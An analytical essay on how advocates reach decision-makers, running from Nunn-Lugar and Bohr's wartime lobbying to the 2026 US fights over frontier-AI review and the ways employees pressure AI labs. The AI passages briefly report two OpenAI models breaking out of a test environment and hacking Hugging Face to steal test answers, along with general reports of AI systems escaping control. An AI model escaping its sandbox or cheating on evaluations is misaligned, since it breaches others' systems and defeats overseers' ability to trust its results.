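In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and failed. The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear warheads, spread across several republics that were beginning to leave. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the US Senate Armed Services Committee, went to Moscow just after the coup attempt and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons, but the answer didn't convince him.

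Nunn's first attempt to do something about it failed. Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, had proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, mostly food and medicine. Nunn wanted to help the Soviets dismantle weapons, and the two men combined their ideas in the annual defence bill. On 5 November a Democrat unexpectedly won a Senate election in Pennsylvania by campaigning on problems at home, and members of both parties concluded that it was a bad time to send money to Moscow. Aspin and Nunn withdrew the proposal about a week later.

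Meanwhile Carter, then a professor, and three co-authors at Harvard were finishing *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how the Soviet military controlled its warheads and what could go wrong if the state broke up. David Hamburg was president of the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that paid for much of this research. He knew both the academics and the senators, which made him a broker in the sense used earlier. On 19 November he, Carter and William Perry, a former Pentagon official then at Stanford, met Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, and Carter explained the findings. Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited about sixteen senators from both parties to breakfast, where Carter explained them again.

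On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for an amendment that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. A separate $100 million was for transporting humanitarian aid. The House agreed within days, and President Bush signed the law on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

The Senate voted on the second proposal less than two weeks after the first was withdrawn. The Pennsylvania result still stood, and the Soviet Union, though weaker, had been falling apart for months. But the request was now smaller and mostly about weapons, and more senators had heard an expert explain the danger. Carter and Perry describe the meetings in *Preventive Defense* (1999), and the dates make it plausible that the briefings mattered. It's hard to say how much, because both changes came at once, and a senator who would never have voted for Soviet food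 aid might have voted to dismantle missiles without a briefing.

Nunn, who mattered most, also didn't need the Harvard group to persuade him. He had been worried since August and had already lost one fight over the issue. The study, written by people who weren't asking for votes, gave him something to show other senators. Lugar's support probably helped as much, since Republicans could follow him without seeming to rescue a Democratic aid bill.

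The senators' source of funding also helped. Nunn and Lugar explain in *Nunn-Lugar Initiative* that the law allowed transfers from existing Pentagon accounts, so nobody had to vote for new spending. But the law allowed the Pentagon to spend the money and did not require it to, and every dollar came out of something else the Pentagon wanted, so officials spent it slowly. A few years later, the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* complained that the programme had done "relatively little" and was paying for things like housing for former Soviet officers.

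The programme picked up after some of its designers joined the government. Perry became deputy defence secretary in 1993 and then secretary, and Carter took the Pentagon post responsible for the programme. Congress began to give it a budget of its own. Laura Holgate, Carter's assistant at Harvard, later ran the programme as a deputy assistant secretary, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. American money helped, but so did years of diplomacy and Moscow's control of the launch codes. The people who ran the programme have written much of its history, and they have probably given the other causes less space.

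### Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British team working on the American atomic bomb. He expected the Soviet Union, which had good physicists, to build its own bomb after the war. If it learned of the American bomb only when it was used, he thought, the allies would probably become rivals in an arms race. Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin early that the project existed and that they hoped to agree on international control, without telling him how to build a bomb. In a memorandum of July 1944, later published in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he argued that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security".

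Bohr had better access than Meselson. In Washington he confided in Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt's who had already heard something of the project. Frankfurter raised the matter with Roosevelt in early 1944. By Frankfurter's account, Roosevelt said the subject worried him to death and that Bohr could tell "our friends in London" that the president was eager to explore safeguards. Bohr treated this as a mission and flew to London in April.

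In London he had the support of Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side of the project. Anderson had already suggested to Churchill in March that they consider telling the Russians. Margaret Gowing, who had access to the government's files for her official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945* (1964), found that Churchill had replied in the margins, writing "on no account" beside the word "collaborate".

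Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. They had about half an hour, and Churchill spent much of it arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr, who spoke softly and in long sentences, hardly got to his point. At the end he asked whether he might write, and Churchill answered that he would be honoured to have a letter from him, but not about politics.

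Churchill had rejected the idea in writing two months before Bohr briefed him, so Bohr's poor presentation was probably not the main reason he failed. Britain also depended on the Americans for its share in the bomb, under a secret 1943 agreement that forbade either country to share information about the bomb with anyone else without the other's consent. Churchill had worked hard for that agreement and did not want it reopened. Bohr's conversation with Roosevelt on 26 August went far better but had no more effect. It lasted over an hour, and Bohr's son Aage, who was working with him, later recalled that Roosevelt had agreed that someone must approach the Russians and had promised to raise it with Churchill.

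Roosevelt did raise it with Churchill in September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. They signed a note rejecting the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb and ordering inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see how close he was to "mortal crimes". He complained that Bohr had discussed the project with Frankfurter and had received a letter from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza inviting him to Moscow, although Bohr had shown the letter to British intelligence and cleared his reply with them. Cherwell, Anderson and others defended Bohr, and he was not arrested, but he lost his influence.

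Bohr and Frankfurter seem to have overrated what they had achieved with Roosevelt, who was well known for letting visitors leave thinking he agreed with them. The only accounts of his encouragement come from their side. Admirers of Bohr may also overrate what was lost. Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb since the early 1940s, so Stalin would have learned little from an official announcement. Nobody knows whether it would have reassured him or whether he would have taken the offer as a trick and carried on building.

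### What the successes had in common

Neither access nor expertise explains why Bohr failed while Meselson and Carter succeeded. Bohr spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill, and few people alive knew more about nuclear physics. Meselson never met Nixon, and Carter briefed senators who each had one vote in a hundred.

In both 1969 and 1991, officials or legislators already had to make a formal decision within months or even days. Kissinger's 1969 review had a deadline and a set of options to choose from, and in 1991 the Senate was about to finish its business for the year. In 1944 nobody had to decide anything about international control, so Roosevelt could be friendly and still do nothing. Meselson's approach to Bundy in the 1960s failed in much the same way, which is some evidence that a friend in the right office isn't enough when nothing requires the friend to act.

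The successful requests also required little sacrifice from the institutions that had to accept them. Laird was willing to give up germ weapons, and $400 million was a small fraction of one per cent of the defence budget. Bohr was asking Churchill to loosen his hold on the most valuable secret of the war, for the benefit of a government he distrusted, with no guarantee of anything in return. His request was also hard to grant in part. The Senate could cut a billion dollars in half and drop most of the food aid, and Nixon could renounce germ weapons and put off a decision on tear gas, but there was no obvious way to tell Stalin only part of the secret.

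Finally, other people could openly take up the causes Meselson and Nunn were pursuing. Scientists and members of Congress were criticising chemical and biological weapons while Meselson wrote his papers, and Nunn could invite sixteen colleagues to breakfast and let them question Carter. Secrecy made this impossible for Bohr. The public and nearly all of Congress did not know the bomb existed, so a sympathetic minister had no outside pressure to point to. Each time Bohr looked for an ally who did not already know about the bomb, he gave Churchill another reason to suspect him.

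## How officials pulled US AI policy in opposite directions in 2026

Trump administration officials disagreed for most of 2026 about whether the government should examine the most powerful AI models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wanted some oversight. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the president's AI adviser, wanted as little as possible, and several technology executives agreed with him. Each side got its way at least once, usually because someone spoke privately to a person who already trusted them.

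The evidence is thinner than for Nixon's decision on germ weapons, because historians don't yet have the memos and phone notes. Reporters learned of most of the private conversations from unnamed officials, who probably had their own views on who should win.

### Sacks leaves his post but keeps his access

On 26 March Sacks said in a television interview that his time as a special government employee was over, Reuters reported. Special government employees may serve only 130 days, which Sacks had spread out, according to The Daily Signal. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The council can only make recommendations, so Sacks had less formal authority than before, but he still went to briefings and could phone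 the president.

Sacks thinks federal regulation would slow American companies and delay the benefits he expects from AI. Kahn (2026) explains in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks also sees the United States in a race with China that it may not survive losing. If he is right about the race, even a modest delay before each release could do serious harm.

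### How a hacking tool reached the Treasury

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model the company said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations and shared it with the US government. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

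Banks were worried about an outage that would leave them unable to send money. Their warnings about payment systems helped trigger Bessent's concern, Mueller (2026) reported two months later in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. A Treasury secretary can take this risk seriously without having a view on superintelligence, because he would face reporters' questions if payments stopped for a day.

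Bessent then took the problem to Wiles. She was receptive to his argument about the financial sector and helped reopen communication with Anthropic, according to Axios, which relied mostly on unnamed sources. This was awkward because the administration was fighting the company in court. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to rule out their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though the court case had put that instruction on hold.

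On 17 April Wiles and Bessent met Amodei at the White House. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* attributes its details to people briefed on the meeting and unnamed officials. Both sides had tried beforehand to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting. A Trump adviser said Wiles was there to "hear Dario out" and work out which complaints on either side were nonsense. Anthropic and the White House both publicly called the meeting productive, and the White House said it had covered "shared approaches and protocols" for dealing with the technology.

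One official who disliked Anthropic complained that the company was using its "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and that the tactic was working. Anthropic did have a lawsuit to settle and a product that agencies wanted. But evidence of the danger also came from outside the company. Kahn reports that tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos.

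### The order that Trump did not sign

By early May the West Wing and the National Security Council were negotiating a testing arrangement with the companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that unnamed people at the companies said they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". They had some reason to expect such steps, since Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the reviews mandatory.

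Then Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly disowned the idea, including Wiles, who wrote on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". She had let Anthropic back in about three weeks earlier, but she evidently didn't want a licensing system. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody was proposing a giant new bureaucracy. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* also reported, citing one unnamed source, that managers told staff at the government's testing centre to take down a web page about new testing agreements without explanation.

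The order that came out of these negotiations was mild. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, went through a leaked draft:

- A company could ask the government whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency would lead the classified tests that set the threshold.
- If the model qualified, the company could give the government and some "trusted partners" access up to 90 days before release, so that they could find and patch software flaws.
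- The Treasury would run a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of such flaws.
- Nothing in the section on reviews authorised mandatory licensing. The drafters had written this in explicitly, presumably because they knew who would object.

Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they were in favour. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on planes.

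Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. According to Politico, which Kahn cites, he told Trump that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week Sacks had attended official briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. An unnamed official said he made the call "unbeknownst to anybody" and had "derailed it". Press accounts collected by Kahn also describe similar calls from Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, and attempts to get the vice-president's staff to object.

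Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. This matches what Sacks reportedly said, but it was also the administration's standard line. Another unnamed source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw the order as something "doomers" wanted. If so, he might have balked even without the calls. The timing still suggests that the calls mattered, since the White House had sent out the invitations only the day before.

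Sacks's objection was stronger than the draft's disclaimer suggests. A president can replace an executive order with a stricter one, so a promise not to license anything would last only as long as presidents wanted it to. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but conceded that it had several other drawbacks. A company that volunteered for a 90-day review would ship later than a rival that didn't. The testing centre might not have enough staff, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials could also use the choice of "trusted partners" to favour some companies over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted these drawbacks because they thought that without an order, the government would keep getting access case by case through back channels, and would write worse rules in a hurry after the first serious attack.

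Both sides also had commercial interests. Musk and Zuckerberg were building their own models, and the two companies that supported the review were their competitors.

Outside pressure did not prevent the order's cancellation. That same week, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters published a letter asking the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted government testing, but it came out the day after the cancellation.

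### A shorter review, and licensing by another route

On 2 June Trump signed a new version. According to CSIS, the text was largely the same, but the government's early access had been cut from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling it the AI industry's "latest victory". It was also a partial victory for Bessent, since Trump had refused to sign twelve days earlier and had now signed most of the same order. Nunn and Lugar got their money to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons in a similar way, by coming back soon with a smaller request.

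The order also reflected who had done the persuading. The Treasury got its clearinghouse, while the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise got consulting roles. Wiles would help decide which models the reviews covered, and CSIS read this as putting political judgement ahead of technical judgement. CSIS doubted that the order would change companies' behaviour much, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements to let the Commerce Department test their models.

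Later in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company had to take Mythos and a second model, Fable, off the market. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime, even though the order had not created one. Lutnick lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, once Anthropic's safety plan satisfied him, according to 张's article *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* on a Chinese financial news site.

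Each side could claim this proved its point. Sacks had warned that the government would end up deciding which models companies could sell. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that it would do so case by case, with no settled rules. Lutnick did both, using existing powers that neither version of the order would have taken away.

### The testing centre loses its independence

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body inside the Commerce Department, was the obvious place to review models, but its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It also lost its director, Collin Burns, in April, within days of hiring him. 张 cites a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason,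 according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

While the order was under discussion, Commerce wanted the centre to lead on evaluating models, and the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves. The June order gave the centre no role. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about this, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. In July, a White House plan for sharing information about software flaws listed many agencies but also left out the centre. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems.

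In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a report by The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. An unnamed Commerce official added that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

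In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The two withheld their names to protect current staff. The centre still had no permanent director. Critics worried that White House staff might change or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

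Both could happen. A test result that goes straight to the president's staff may get more attention inside the government, even if nobody outside sees it. The centre was never very independent, since its department's secretary could overrule it. For outside researchers, the centre's silence is probably the bigger loss, because its reports were among the few assessments of these models that the companies had not written themselves.

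### An accord, a task force and some dates

The June order asked officials to design the voluntary reviews, and they finished a framework in August. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. This secrecy raises a legitimacy problem. By early October Commerce had reviewed the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through a voluntary process, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Curi. It isn't clear whether these reviews followed the August framework or the older testing agreements.

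Meanwhile, senior officials were meeting almost daily to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Public pressure was growing too. In July, AI company employees had asked the government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support tools for slowing AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control raised further concern.

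The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September was quite different from the June order. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg explaining to reporters that companies would review risks internally, outside auditors would check them, and boards of directors would independently review the auditors' reports. He called it "a start". In May he had reportedly phoned Trump to stop a voluntary government review. He could support the accord without contradicting himself because it left the checking to the companies and auditors they would hire.

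Officials who opposed regulation also got a large role in the task force that Trump set up soon afterwards under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael of the Pentagon became one of its three vice-chairs. According to Curi, Michael and Sacks were on the opposite side from Bessent and Wiles, who worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Michael's side feared that new rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. The second fear is reasonable, since such rules can cost smaller rivals more.

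Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller in November, days after the Republicans lost control of Congress, and said she would move to his political operation, according to Whisnant's *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (2026). Miller then began removing people loyal to Wiles. Raw Story's *Stephen Miller 'cleaning house' while Trump shames his latest casualty* (2026), relaying a Politico report, links the fall of Cairncross to these removals.

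In June, Axios wrote that Wiles was not usually involved in AI policy from day to day. The Information reported in December that by the time she left, she was coordinating the many departments that dealt with AI. Her role may have grown over the summer, or she may have settled disputes between departments without following the details.

On 3 December the task force met the six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the task force and the companies agreed for the accord's commitments. The first report of these relied on an unnamed official, but the White House published the dates that evening.

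| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for building technical controls into its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Set its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

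The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and the companies also promised plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The auditors have no set date to finish, and the accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The January deadlines also fall around when the task force's 120 days run out, so it is uncertain who will check whether the companies meet them.

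### Whether a concrete threat worked better than a general warning

An advocate might conclude from Bessent's change of mind that officials respond to specific dangers in their own area and ignore general warnings about AI. Four attempts at persuasion from the spring provide a rough test of this idea.

| Who reached whom | Argument | Was it part of the listener's job? | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
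| Banks to Bessent | Hackers with AI could stop payments | Yes | Bessent pressed for a response | Press report |
| Bessent to Wiles | AI threatened the financial sector | Only indirectly | A meeting with Amodei | Unnamed sources for her reasons; both sides confirmed the meeting |
| Bannon and allies to Trump | The government should approve powerful models | Yes | None visible before the signing fell through | Public letter |
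| Sacks to Trump | Reviews would become licences and help China | Yes | Trump cancelled the signing | Unnamed officials for the call; Trump gave his reason publicly |

The first two attempts fit the claim well. Sacks's fits less well, because his prediction about what a later president might do was vaguer than a payments outage, yet he seems to have won. But he tied it to China, which Trump talked about constantly, so what the listener already cares about may matter more than how specific the danger is. Wiles's case supports this. She was not responsible for banks, but any chief of staff would want to avoid a financial crisis months before an election.

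We also can't test the claim properly, because nobody has reported how Bessent reacted to a general warning about AI before Mythos existed. In April he had both a new argument and a new model that could break into real software. A year earlier, the same banks might have failed to persuade him with an equally specific memo about what such a model could do.

The accord is harder to explain this way. It deals with AI systems that don't do what their makers intend, a problem that no one department has special responsibility for. Safety researchers had warned about something close to this in general terms for years, and their warnings seem to have gained force once there were incidents to point to. Public alarm and an approaching election probably helped too, and the accounts of September don't show how much each cause mattered.

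Arguing from an official's own responsibilities also limits what the official will do. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), published as the June order's first deadlines approached, pointed out that the order was about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly. An advocate who had used the payments argument to raise the risk of AI systems escaping control would have ended up with a useful clearinghouse for software flaws, but would have needed a second argument, and possibly a different official, to get action on that risk.

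### What happened to the gains when people left

Six people involved in these events left their posts between March and November: Sacks, Burns, Fall, Wiles, Cairncross and Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser and ally of Sacks. In the earlier worked example, a statute became the better choice when turnover reached about 10% a year, and turnover in this group was far higher.

Sacks is the main exception to the idea that influence ends with the job. He stopped an executive order two months after leaving. This may be because Trump, his connection, was still president. In the lobbying data, a former aide's connection lost value when the senator left office. Wiles may also keep her influence, since she moved to Trump's political operation and can presumably still phone him.

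Krishnan planned to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council official who had worked with him and Sacks, was already carrying on their work inside the White House. Having a successor in place is a fairly easy way to protect a policy effort when someone leaves, and their side had arranged this before it was needed.

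People who relied on Wiles for access were more exposed to her departure. Cairncross lost his job within two weeks of Miller's first day, although he had also clashed with Bessent, who thought him too slow. The testing centre's three officials were to report to two people, one of whom was now gone. Anthropic lost Wiles, who as chief of staff had agreed to hear it out in April. Her part in choosing which models to review probably passed to Miller, if the order assigns it to the chief of staff and not to her by name. That safeguard would then depend on his judgement.

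The accord did better. Less than a month after Miller took over, the companies agreed to the dates it had lacked in September. It was public, had six signatures, and had a task force to follow it up, so it could survive without Wiles. But officials who disliked regulation also had no strong reason to end it, since it required little of them, and Michael attended the December meeting as a vice-chair. The August framework is a better test of what Wiles and Bessent achieved, because it lets the government look at a model before release. However, the framework is unpublished, so if officials quietly stopped using it, hardly anyone outside the companies would know.

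## How employees change what AI companies do and ask for

The September accord leaves most of the checking to the companies. Their employees will do most of it, and some want stricter rules than their employers have accepted. They can press for those rules in several ways, from how they word a test report to threatening to resign. How well each method works depends largely on how much trouble the company would have if it ignored the employees.

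### Writing the rules and raising concerns

The people who draft a company's safety framework make some of its later decisions in advance. OpenAI, for example, has pledged that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, it will pause development until it can build better controls. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Several outside experts think the incident may have crossed the critical threshold, though OpenAI has not confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The framework may have had nothing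 to do with that pause. But because somebody at OpenAI had written it, outsiders had a published standard to cite, even though OpenAI's managers decide whether a model meets it.

Test reports work similarly. Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft that the team "could not rule out" that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and five colleagues read it. An executive who then deletes the sentence leaves a record of the deletion. This is a reason for evaluators to state concerns in the report early and plainly.

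Most concerns never get as far as a document, because a manager has to take an interest first. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) calls employees' efforts to win that interest "issue selling". It starts from the observation that senior managers face far more problems than they can attend to, so employees compete for attention before anyone weighs the merits. An employee has to choose how to describe the issue, whether to attach it to another issue, whether to raise it privately or in a meeting, and whether to go alone or with others.

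Suppose an evaluator has five days to test a model and thinks she needs twenty. She could point out to the research lead that the EU code recommends at least twenty business days, and that a serious finding just before the launch would delay it anyway. This would probably work better than calling five days irresponsible. She could also ask the company to include the testing time in the release checklist it is already revising, and bring someone from the security team who has the same complaint.

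Dutton and Ashford's paper was theoretical, but their later study with two colleagues, *Moves That Matter* (2001), drew on 82 accounts of such attempts from managers at a hospital. The managers emphasised knowing who would be affected, which ways of raising an issue the organisation considered acceptable, and where its strategy was going. A safety researcher newly arrived from a university may know none of this, however good their research is.

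Describing a risk as a business problem also has a drawback for people who care about it for other reasons. In 1995, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully called such people "tempered radicals", meaning people committed both to an organisation and to a cause that conflicts with its dominant culture. One example is an engineer who works hard at an AI company but thinks such companies are moving dangerously fast. Meyerson and Scully recommended pursuing small wins, which attract less opposition and show what the organisation will tolerate, and keeping close ties with people outside who share the cause, partly to avoid being co-opted. Someone who puts off an awkward request until after the next promotion may eventually stop wanting to make it. People in both the organisation and the cause may also see a tempered radical as a hypocrite. These ideas come mainly from interviews and the two scholars'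 own experience, so they describe the position well but don't show how often the approach works.

Employees can apply more direct pressure by refusing to do a task. In 2018 a group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for some military contracts, and managers postponed it, Bloomberg reported at the time. Refusing works when few other people can do the job. It is probably becoming less effective because managers now have other ways to get the work done. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code.

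### The threat to leave

Top AI researchers are scarce, and rivals will usually hire them quickly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. Many of the signers also stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal put at risk, so the letter is weak evidence of their views on safety.

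A board that dismisses its chief executive can't run the company if the staff leave too. An employee who takes a safety concern to the board is therefore more likely to get a smaller remedy, such as an outside review or a delayed release, unless many colleagues share the concern.

OpenAI staff used their leverage against the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million and that it was "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

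*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits staff with making Brockman back down. The argument had gone on for months, and on 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had shown employees a blog post on OpenAI's policy views before publication. Emarat Al Youm's headline, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), attributes the retreat to fear of losing talent to Anthropic. Public criticism was also intense, and Brockman had already paid half the money, so staff pressure was probably one of several causes. Still, many employees wanted the opposite of what Brockman was doing, and he stopped.

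Employees have much less leverage when companies are cutting jobs. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google in 2018, told Fortune that layoffs had reduced tech workers' influence and made it harder for them to organise.

### Employees with money to give

Employees can also use their own money to influence the rules their companies face. Anton Leicht expects many of them to become very rich when the leading AI companies go public. In *The Flood*, he argues that staff who care about safety could do a lot of good with this money, but that Washington has too few organisations able to spend it well. Donating depends much less on the employer than the other ways employees can exert influence, because a donor doesn't need a manager's approval or a colleague's signature.

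Leicht's main cautionary example is the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a network that backs safety rules, supported Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature. Leading the Future opposed him. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost. He said afterwards that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". Leicht thinks it also frightened other candidates away from the subject, because taking any position on AI might bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

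Leicht's second worry is that a few organisations choose which safety proposals get support. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had published a draft bill that would turn the strongest state AI laws into federal law and fund the government's testing centre, but would override many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft, which may bias his account, and he concedes that it would probably have failed anyway. But he argues that politicians now have less reason to offer similar compromises.

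Leicht therefore wants donors to support many groups with different politics and, before the money arrives, to tell those groups what they would fund. That would make it harder for opponents to attack "AI safety money" as a single bloc. It might also produce several weak organisations that contradict each other when they lobby the same senator. He admits that rich donors spending this much on elections is unattractive, but argues that they will spend it anyway. Other voters may reasonably object that people who got rich from AI should not have the largest say in how governments regulate it.

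### Project Maven and what Google learned

Joint letters are the most visible way employees press AI companies to change. The most famous one concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its Maven contract and promise not to build technology for war. Managers resisted at first, and several employees resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms.

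This success lasted about seven years. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, and in spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

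*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the second protest failed. Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise in 2018. It had not clearly told employees that it was negotiating, so some didn't know there was anything to oppose. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that refused. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal from inside the company.

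Google's managers had evidently learned from the Maven dispute. Employees who win a dispute can't assume the same tactic will be available next time, so they have reason to ask for something harder to reverse than a statement of principles.

### We Will Not Be Divided

Before Google signed, some of its employees had tried to organise with employees of OpenAI. In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, they published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let their models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, nearly 400 of them from Google. The total later approached a thousand, according to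 TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

The letter accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. It added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

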